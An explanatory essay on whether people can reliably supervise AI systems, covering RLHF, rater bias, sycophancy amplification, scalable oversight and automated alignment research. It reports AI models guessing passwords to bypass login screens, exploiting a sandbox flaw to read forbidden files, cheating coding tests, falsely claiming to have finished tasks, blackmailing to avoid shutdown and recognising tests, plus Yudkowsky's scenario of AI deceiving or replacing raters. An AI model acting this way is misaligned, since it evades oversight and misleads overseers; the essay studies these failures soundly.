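# Whether people can reliably supervise the AI systems they build

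## What people do when they supervise an AI system

Supervising an AI system means saying what it should do, observing what it does, judging the result and correcting it. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers now connect these models to other software so that they can write code, run commands and browse the web. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They feed it text, score its attempts at tasks, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it to raise the scores. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the text they choose and how they score its attempts. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts it.

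Supervising an AI system involves specification and checking. Specification means stating what people want, as a reward, a written rule, a test or an example. Checking means judging whether a given piece of behaviour is what they wanted. An editor specifies when commissioning an article and checks when reading the draft. Training is based on the assumption that people can do both.

### From training data to daily use

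In September 2026, the company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Fable 5.1 with a *System Card* (2026) that describes its training data. The data came from the public web, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Anthropic removed duplicates, then filtered the rest using classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. This filtering depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which categories of text the programs should discard.

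After this first stage, Anthropic trained the model further towards the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the company wants its models to behave. This is specification by rule. The company also pays crowd workers, recruited through data-work platforms, to do "preference selection", evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. People who score or compare outputs are called raters.

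A program can score some outputs without a human rater, for example by checking a maths answer against the known one or running tests on a piece of code. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, calls training of this kind "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes it as the newest type. It still depends on human judgement, because people write the tests and can get them wrong. When Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 to operate a computer, a small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password. The scoring favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords such as "admin123", or created new access keys to get round the screen. Staff noticed this fairly early by reading records of the model's attempts.

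Anthropic then tested the model on tasks that had not shown the flaw in training. The model tried to guess login details in every attempt, and in about a fifth of attempts it tried something more drastic. Every other Claude model in the comparison also guessed passwords every time, so the result does not show how much the faulty tasks in this training run contributed. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

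Developers also audit models before release. For Fable 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts, other models reviewed far more, and Anthropic generated tens of thousands to probe for particular faults. An outside partner found that, in one trial out of thousands, the model had used a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic's own evaluations had not found this. The partner then searched older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, which seems fair, since the model altered nothing outside the evaluation and did not hide what it had done.

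Once a model is in use, the person judging its actions is often its user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Users approved 97% of these requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). By August 2026 the company had changed the default on most of its plans. Under the new default, a classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The people who built the classifier have therefore made in advance some of the decisions that users used to make.

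Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements are critical at every stage of this process. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and missing expertise. Fable 5.1 is evidence for at least the first claim.

### How comparisons become a training signal

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model learns to produce outputs that a predictor of human ratings scores highly. Lambert traces the method's origin to "hard-to-specify problems". Few people could write down a formula for a good reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, but most can say which of two replies they would rather receive, and RLHF requires only that judgement.

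The standard procedure, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT, runs as follows.

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers when someone asks it something. This takes roughly 10,000 examples.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this.
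3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
4. The first model answers a further batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers, so no rater needs to read them. It applies what it learned from a limited number of human choices to any answer the first model may produce.

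To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Suppose that answer A has score a and answer B has score b. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%.

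Training starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B. The algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If raters pick A in 73 out of 100 comparisons, A's score ends up about one point higher than B's.

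A reward model's prediction of which answer a rater will prefer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the higher-scored answer the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of 2 and 1, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". If both answers to a medical question are wrong, a rater who must choose will still pick one. The comparison doesn't record that both were wrong, and the reward model will learn to score the chosen answer higher.

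There is a further difficulty in the last step. The reward model has learned from the kinds of answer that raters compared, and its scores mean less for answers unlike those. An algorithm that pursues high scores without restraint tends to find such answers. Developers therefore maximise

average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities for different outputs have moved from where they stood before this step (the technical name is KL divergence), and β is a number the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty limits how far training can exploit a mistake in the reward model, but it does nothing to correct the mistake.

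RLHF is now one of several components of training. According to Lambert, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned mostly from problems with checkable answers, and its developers added reward models for general preferences at the end. Preferences can also come from AI feedback or automatic verifiers, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. When one AI model compares another's outputs using written rules, people supply the rules rather than the comparisons.

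### When a judgement is wrong

Identifying a rater's mistakes requires ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the rater. Researchers can test code by running it and check exam answers against a key. For harder material, they usually rely on an expert. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design in which non-experts supervise a model without expert help, and experts grade how well they did only at the end.

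The Alignment Project, a research fund that works with the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that people could in theory know how good an output is, even if nobody can tell right away. This assumption is reasonable for code and arithmetic but much less obvious for questions of taste or values, where two raters may disagree without either being mistaken. Evidence about "errors" in those areas therefore deserves more suspicion.

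The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge approves, can be very different from the judge's overall accuracy. A judge who sees 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and approves them all is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%. In training, the model is rewarded for each wrong output the judge approves, and it then produces more like it. Similarly, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself show how many harmful requests users approved, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes.

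It also matters whether mistakes cancel out. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a moment's inattention, have no consistent direction. Systematic errors go in the same direction on the same kind of case, so averaging over people does not remove them. Suppose A is a correct answer, B is a wrong answer in better prose, and attentive raters choose A 73% of the time, which puts A one point ahead on the scale above. If a fifth of the choices become coin flips, A's share falls to about 68% and its lead to about 0.78 points. A still wins, and more comparisons will make that clearer. But if the better prose misleads most raters and 60% of them choose B, the reward model will put B ahead by about 0.4 points. Adding more raters would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

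Psychologists have documented many biases that could cause such errors. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention that an irrelevant third option can shift people's choice between two others, and that a number someone has just seen can skew their next estimate. They believe the same biases distort the feedback used to train commercial AI systems. They concede that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, so the psychology alone cannot establish how large the effects are in RLHF.

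Reliable supervision becomes a more pressing problem as models become more capable than the people who rate them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues define it as the ability to provide labels, reward signals or critiques that remain effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The Alignment Project describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, for instance by having one AI model criticise another's work or having two debate.

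### Three claims in one

The claim that people cannot reliably supervise AI systems contains three claims: that people are bad at specifying what they want, that they are bad at checking what the system does, and that they overestimate how well they do both. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

A person may know exactly what they want and still be unable to tell whether an AI system has produced it. The Alignment Project gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. "Code that runs" is a clear specification, so the judges' only difficulty is checking whether the code meets it. That difficulty would largely disappear if they could run the program.

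With the login screens, by contrast, Anthropic's staff specified the tasks badly but checked the results well. The scoring rewarded password guessing, which nobody wanted, and staff who read the records recognised the behaviour as a fault. RLHF depends on people finding it easier to recognise what they like than to describe it, and would have little point otherwise.

Overrating one's own judgement is a separate problem of calibration, which is how well a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. One rater might be certain about 40 cases out of 100 and get them all right, then admit to guessing on the other 60 and get half of them right, for a total of 70 correct. A second rater might get 80 correct but be certain about all 100. The second is more accurate, but a developer may do better with the first, because the 60 doubtful cases can go to an expert. The developer can't use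 the second rater's confidence to tell the 20 mistakes from the 80 correct answers. The Alignment Project asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident judgements, or to well-calibrated raters. Weighting by confidence would help only with the first rater, because the second is equally confident about every case.

This is also why the third claim matters so much to the other two. People can rewrite a test they know is faulty, or ask for help with a question they know is beyond them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers cases where they do not know. It argues that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness", and systematic errors can go undetected until after someone has relied on the results. Fable 5's earlier escape from its sandbox was a mild case of a fault that no one noticed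 until they had a reason to look for it. Evidence for one of the three claims therefore should not be counted as evidence for the others. An experiment in which raters approve many wrong answers shows that they checked badly, but not whether they knew they were guessing.

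## The view that people supervise poorly and fail to notice

The most pessimistic writers on supervision believe that people state their wishes badly, check outputs badly, and do not notice that they have done so. These writers do not expect better learning algorithms to help, because an algorithm that learns from people's judgements also learns their mistakes, and a better algorithm learns them more thoroughly.

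Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the argument bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, published by Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI. In point 20, Yudkowsky writes that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so even a system that learns accurately from their feedback gets a distorted description of what people want.

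In a hypothetical case, raters mostly prefer correct answers but also like footnotes, even ones that don't support the text. A reward model that scores only correctness predicts their choices less well than one that also adds points for footnotes, so training will settle on the second.

The drift penalty in RLHF was meant for cases where the reward model predicts raters' judgments inaccurately. In this case it predicts them accurately, but the judgments themselves are wrong. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the territory and not the map, meaning that the fault lies in the ratings and no improvement to the algorithm would fix it.

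### Why more raters may not help

The argument depends on people making the same errors. Suppose 101 raters independently judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if something in the question misleads every rater, the majority will be wrong, even with 10,001 raters.

The trap question doesn't have to mislead every rater. If it lowers each rater's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, the majority of the 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) draws the same lesson from Condorcet's jury theorem, the result behind this arithmetic: majority voting strengthens weakly good judgements and makes weakly bad ones worse. The error can't be detected from the vote split, because about 61 raters will typically agree on the wrong answer to the trap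 question, the same number that typically agree on the right answer to the ordinary one.

Irving and Askell wrote their paper to get social scientists to study how often real questions contain such traps. They give four reasons why people's answers to questions about what an AI system should do may be unreliable. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They lack specialist knowledge. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, take more computation than anyone can do in their head. And what counts as correct may depend on the customs of a particular community, which people may report wrongly if asked in the wrong way.

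Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer usually exists. They suggest defining it as the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium". This definition gives "systematic error" a meaning even for questions of value, but the meaning is rather theoretical, since nobody can run the procedure and compare people's actual answers with the result.

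They also expected the problem to grow. A system that outperforms people even in a narrow field may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human judgements may have no standard of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

Irving and Askell saw a small example of this when they staged a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, in which one expert told the truth, another lied, and a layperson judged. In the first debate, the layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never realised what the judge was thinking and so never corrected it. Letting the judge ask questions in a second debate fixed that particular problem. One anecdote can't show how common such mistakes are, and they did not claim to know. They thought it unclear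 whether people are good enough judges, which makes them less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks, of which biased and context-sensitive judgement is the closest to Yudkowsky's point. A good example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after researchers control for whether it is true. The same answer can therefore get a different rating depending on what the user said first.

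Disagreement about values also limits how well people can supervise AI. Irving and Askell mention trust games, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Whether it is proper to return at least half may depend on the community. A reward model trained on communities that disagree about this has no single correct preference to learn.

Limits on people's attention and on how much they can review matter most in auditing. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an auditor watching a stream of AI activity that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure.

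Limited counterfactual reasoning here means, roughly, that people struggle to work out what would happen if things went differently. A rater who compares two plans for a city's buses has to imagine the city under each plan, and will see at most one of them carried out. Expertise-limited verification covers cases where the rater doesn't know enough to check. For instance, a rater may need detailed knowledge of both medicine and law to say whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice.

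Not all of these produce the shared errors that Yudkowsky's argument requires. Disagreement about values isn't an error. Lapses of attention all favour approval, even though they look random, because an auditor who misses a fault lets it through. Missing expertise produces shared errors when raters fall back on the same substitute, such as confident prose, but not when they simply guess, because their errors then cancel out.

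### How training enlarges a small error

Training can make raters' mistakes much more frequent as well as copy them. As a second illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question are wrong but so persuasive that raters score them above every correct answer. Someone who takes a single answer has a 1% chance of getting one of these. If a developer draws 100 answers and keeps the best-rated one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, because one such answer among the hundred is enough to outscore all the correct ones. With 500 answers, the chance is above 99%. The raters are no worse than before, but keeping the best-rated answer selects for answers they misjudge.

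Developers do select answers in this way, and they call it best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues proved a formula for its effect. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows some unwanted behaviour and 0 for one that does not, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Then

rise in the behaviour's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities go up and down together. When N is 100, U^(N−1) is 1 for the top answer, about 0.37 for an answer at the 99th percentile, and practically zero for an answer in the middle. So what matters is which kind of answer sits at the very top of the scale. In the illustration the formula gives a rise of 62 percentage points, from 1% to 63%, which agrees with the direct count.

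RLHF can similarly turn a modest preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β is the weight on the drift penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer in better prose, which puts its score about 0.4 points ahead, and that the model originally gave that answer 10% of the time. After training, the model gives the wrong answer about 14% of the time if β is 1, and about 86% of the time if β is 0.1.

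Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' preferences create such a gap in scores. If the reward model can fit those preferences exactly, the gap depends on the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer and the chance that they don't. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating the gap. For example, suppose there are ten equally common pairs of answers. In nine of them, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which contributes about 0.4 each, or 3.6 in all. In the tenth, they choose it only 1% of the time, which contributes −4.6. The average is negative, so the reward model gives correcting answers higher scores on average. A few cases in which nearly every rater recognises the error can outweigh many in which a small majority is fooled.

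To see how often the gap arises in practice, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When they applied best-of-N to those prompts, sycophancy increased as N grew.

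On the other prompts, stronger selection made the answers less sycophantic. This counts against the most pessimistic reading, because selection amplifies whatever the reward model scores higher, and for most of these prompts that was the truthful answer. The amplification also fades when the original model already gives the right answer with high probability, since it then produces few wrong ones to select. The theorems assume unlimited rating data and exact optimisation, which no developer has. Still, a reward model that scores the user's mistake higher on a third of such questions has a serious fault, and point 20 gives reason to expect faults of this kind.

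The mechanism extends beyond sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biases that arise from changes in the rater's state. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* likewise attributes errors that end up in the trained system to limited cognition under time pressure.

One possible remedy is to rely less on raters. Shapira and colleagues think their results favour feedback from explicit rules or from other models, which need not inherit the raters' biases. But people have to write the rules, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that written principles, like reward models and preference data, are proxies that may fail to capture what people intended. On that view, a developer who replaces raters with rules avoids mistakes in checking the model's output but risks mistakes in specifying what it should do.

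### Research that people cannot check

The pessimists worry more about using AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people want, than about mistaken answers to history questions, which do limited damage and which somebody may look up. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents gather evidence on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the probability is high enough, people deploy the system, which then helps to assess its successor.

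Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no agent is trying to sabotage the work, but they think the plan could still fail because it depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since few people could write down the rule, but people do it reliably. A fuzzy task is also hard to supervise if human judgement about the result is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding what laboratory results imply about a powerful system's behaviour in the real world. Researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

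Another such task is combining evidence whose weaknesses overlap. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rest on the same theory of how such systems work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of danger start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If they amount to one piece of evidence counted ten times, it should fall only to 33%. An assessment that treats them as independent could therefore be far too confident even if each paper is sound on its own.

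Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overoptimistic safety assessment, because they might discover the error only by releasing a dangerous system.

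Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. There will also be far more research to review, much of it from agents with the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Humans may eventually be unable to understand some of the arguments.

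Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, replies in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* to Jan Leike, who is more hopeful about automated research. Pfau argues that human science can be trusted because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that research by a few closely related models would lack these safeguards. He also argues that people could not pick out the doubtful judgements and check only those. An agent that writes code for an experiment is constantly deciding what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and there are too many of these decisions for people to check them all.

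This argument depends heavily on the definition. If human judgement is systematically flawed on these tasks by definition, then human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. It is less clear how much of alignment research fits the definition. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is reasonably optimistic about the more empirical part, and thinks the greatest difficulty is in work that resembles philosophy or futurism, where people have a worse record. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote this paper, the paper on the five bottlenecks and the 2019 paper with Askell, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent papers would be.

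### Present systems and far more capable ones

The claim that training absorbs and amplifies raters' shared errors applies to existing systems. Shapira and colleagues found this fault in the public reward models they tested, and experiments with human judges can measure whether RLHF raises the judges' false positive rates. Limited attention and expertise also affect anyone who audits a model today.

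The claim that people fail to notice errors is weaker for present systems. Bowkis and colleagues list many faults in models from the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. But developers published those figures themselves, and no honest attempt at the tasks could have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their warning about undetected errors mainly concerns future agents that would take over the hardest judgements in research.

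In point 20, Yudkowsky also claims that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. He reasons that a high rating is evidence of good behaviour only while the rater has not been deceived and is still in charge. A sufficiently capable system could also get high ratings by deceiving the raters, corrupting them or replacing them with something that always approves. His conclusion requires a much more capable system than a model that flatters its users, which exploits a weakness in its raters but is nowhere near able to replace them.

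Yudkowsky argues that people could not check a powerful system's plans even if they saw them in full. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. A failure by such a system could also kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from it and try again. Yudkowsky does not require perfect safety, and would accept a system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

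Yudkowsky says that these problems do not show up in the same way in today's systems, and expects many of them to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous. This part of the view is therefore hard to test, because good behaviour by current models would be little evidence against it and a reward model that scores flattery highly is little evidence for it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems in the laboratory first. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they correctly predicted which problems were coming and found solutions that still worked on the more capable system, but doubts that they could do both.

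## The view that people supervise well enough

Optimists about supervision accept that raters make mistakes but dispute how much this matters. They argue that imperfect judges may still recognise good work they could not have produced, and may get many chances to correct errors.

Jan Leike has defended this view at length, first at OpenAI and now as head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike proposed that AI systems do most alignment research while people focus on judging it. The proposal relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation".

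### Judging compared with producing

The clearest cases of work that is easier to check than to do come from computer science. Someone seating 200 wedding guests at a fixed number of tables, so that no two enemies share one, can check a finished plan by looking at each table once, but finding a plan may require searching through an enormous number of arrangements. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of such problems, no method can find a solution quickly in every case, even though checking one is always fast.

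Leike thinks judging something is also easier than doing it in much of ordinary life. A sport is worth watching only if most spectators can tell who is ahead and hardly any of them could play as well. People who could never build a smartphone can compare two of them. Employers have to appraise work in less time than their staff spend doing it. If they learned nothing from brief appraisals, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped appraisals would do better.

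Leike's example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is less impressive than it looks, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since they may share a mistake. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

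Proponents also argue that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every other developer would have to solve it again. Anyone who hopes that people will solve alignment without help from AI therefore assumes that people can recognise a solution.

Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. Shoppers can compare phones but not nutritional supplements, because finding out what is in a pill takes expensive laboratory equipment. As a result, the market is often full of poor products. Code may be easy to judge if you can run it. But if it might contain something dangerous, you have to find the flaw by reading, and rewriting the program from scratch could be less work.

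Judging is also harder when the producer wants to deceive the judge. Leike gives the example of a malicious system that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will read the training code and find nothing wrong.

### Flaws that the judge does not know to look for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks judges often don't know what to look for, even when nobody is deceiving them. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects that research into an ordinary household good, such as a keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would usually reveal a defect that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice such defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

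For example, someone may sit at a badly placed screen for hours, tilting their head without noticing. Their neck hurts later, and it takes some investigation to connect the pain with the screen. They were free to inspect the desk closely before buying it, but they didn't know the angle mattered.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had refuted a different claim. A buyer may overlook a flaw in a chair and still find it easier to choose a decent chair than to build one, so judging can be difficult and still be easier than producing. Leike draws the same distinction in a podcast interview (Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

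Wentworth answers that some flaws matter too much to miss. If people's survival depends on one property of an AI system, and that property is hard to check, it doesn't help that the others are easy to check. A chair is good enough if it is better than the one its buyer would have built, but that standard is too low for a powerful AI system, which has to be safe.

A fairly good judge can still approve mostly unsound proposals if sound ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer approves 90% of sound safety proposals and 10% of unsound ones. If half of all proposals are sound, 90% of the approved ones will be sound. But if only one in a hundred is sound, then out of 1,000 proposals the reviewer will approve 9 sound ones and 99 unsound ones, so only about 8% of the approved proposals will be sound. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, and picking out a sound proposal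 may still be much easier than writing one.

Training a model on the reviewer's verdicts could make this worse. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike, objects that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Best-of-N sampling likewise selects persuasive wrong answers. Leike concedes that developers can over-optimise any measure of research quality, but expects some measures to be useful for a while first.

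### Which research people can judge

Carlsmith is sympathetic to Leike's plan but thinks its prospects depend on the kind of research. Some alignment research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can settle many disagreements by running another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of judging such work.

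Conceptual research is harder to judge. It includes theories of how AI systems might go wrong and overall arguments that a system is safe. Researchers can only think and argue about these, as philosophers do, and their disagreements tend to persist. Carlsmith sees the same pattern in the sciences, where economists often can't run controlled experiments and physicists struggle to resolve debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

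Carlsmith also finds a gap in the argument that people must already be able to recognise good alignment research. They recognise it in the work of other people, who are usually trying to do it well. Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate may look at who wrote it rather than check the equations. People may have much less evidence that an AI system was trying to get things right, so they have to rely more on evaluating the research itself.

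Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual research. Commercial pressure should help, because companies that want AI systems to design products or cure diseases also need to judge work that has no simple score. But better methods may arrive too late for alignment. Someone also has to combine all the experimental results into an estimate of risk, a task Carlsmith considers partly conceptual. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists this as one of its hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

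### Results from 2025

By January 2026, Leike had test results to support the optimism. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that models from early 2025 were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the time would blackmail people to prevent a shutdown. Leike sent colleagues at Anthropic a nervous memo that "didn't age well".

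Anthropic measures such behaviour by automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. A third model scores the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on this measure than the Claude models released that May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it.

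Leike thinks the main lesson is that simple fixes worked. Anthropic made some example responses, training scenarios and data for the reward model to stop models from turning against the people they work for, as in the blackmail cases. The behaviour fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

This is good evidence that developers can remove faults they have found, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for, since an audit measures only the behaviour that its scenarios provoke and the judging model detects. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic removed a dataset that it found was making Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. The final model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, so Leike believes that test recognition accounts for little of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models.

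These methods require people to read and understand what models produce, and Leike doesn't expect them to work in the same way on superhuman systems. But he argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model could then work out how to align more capable ones, so people would never need to supervise a superintelligence directly. Human researchers could follow the first model's work because it would be in their own field.

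The argument is weaker if the model's abilities are uneven. Filan said in the interview that AI systems are rarely exactly human-level at anything, and a system that is average at designing experiments might be far better than its supervisors at mathematics. People who are able to read the research also might not read it. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

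Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite devoting much of its scalable oversight research to them. Leike's best guess is that thinking for longer doesn't improve answers on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have an answer key, so the methods had little improvement to build on. Leike acknowledges that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but much of it has measurable goals. Where it requires good taste in choosing experiments, models could try many, keep the interesting findings and replicate them several times. Pfau's objection that closely related models share mistakes applies here, because ten replications by the same model might all contain the same misreading.

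### Supervision that need not be exact

Other optimists argue that training can succeed even when people's description of what they want is somewhat wrong. Pessimists have traditionally argued that human values are too complex to write down, and so fragile that omitting one, such as the value of consciousness, could make the future worthless. The researcher Katja Grace doubts that the problem is this hard. Someone describing a face in writing may forget the nostrils, but a program that learns from photographs will include them, and the faces it produces look like faces even if they are slightly off. Grace expects a system that learns values from examples to make similarly small errors.

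The comparison is weaker for a system that searches for extremes. A program that searches for the image a face recogniser scores highest may find a pattern no person would call a face. Errors in learned values may also have a consistent direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will bring it about. Patients who think long appointments lead to better care may rate them highly, and a system trained on those ratings may make appointments longer without any benefit.

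Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward doesn't have to describe the goal at all. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms,

change to the model = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

If a model gets a reward for picking up litter, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Doubling the reward doubles the adjustment, but nothing in the formula makes the model want reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky, Turner gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog for raising its front paws slightly, although that isn't the behavior the trainer is aiming for.

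Yudkowsky warned about a system that maximises the rewards people assign. Turner agrees that such a system would be dangerous. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he is 95% confident that any grading procedure would give high marks to some inputs for the wrong reasons. But only a system whose goal is high marks has a reason to look for those inputs. A system whose goal is to make diamonds, for example, gains nothing by fooling a judge of diamonds. Turner therefore thinks developers should try to produce the second kind of system instead of a flawless judge.

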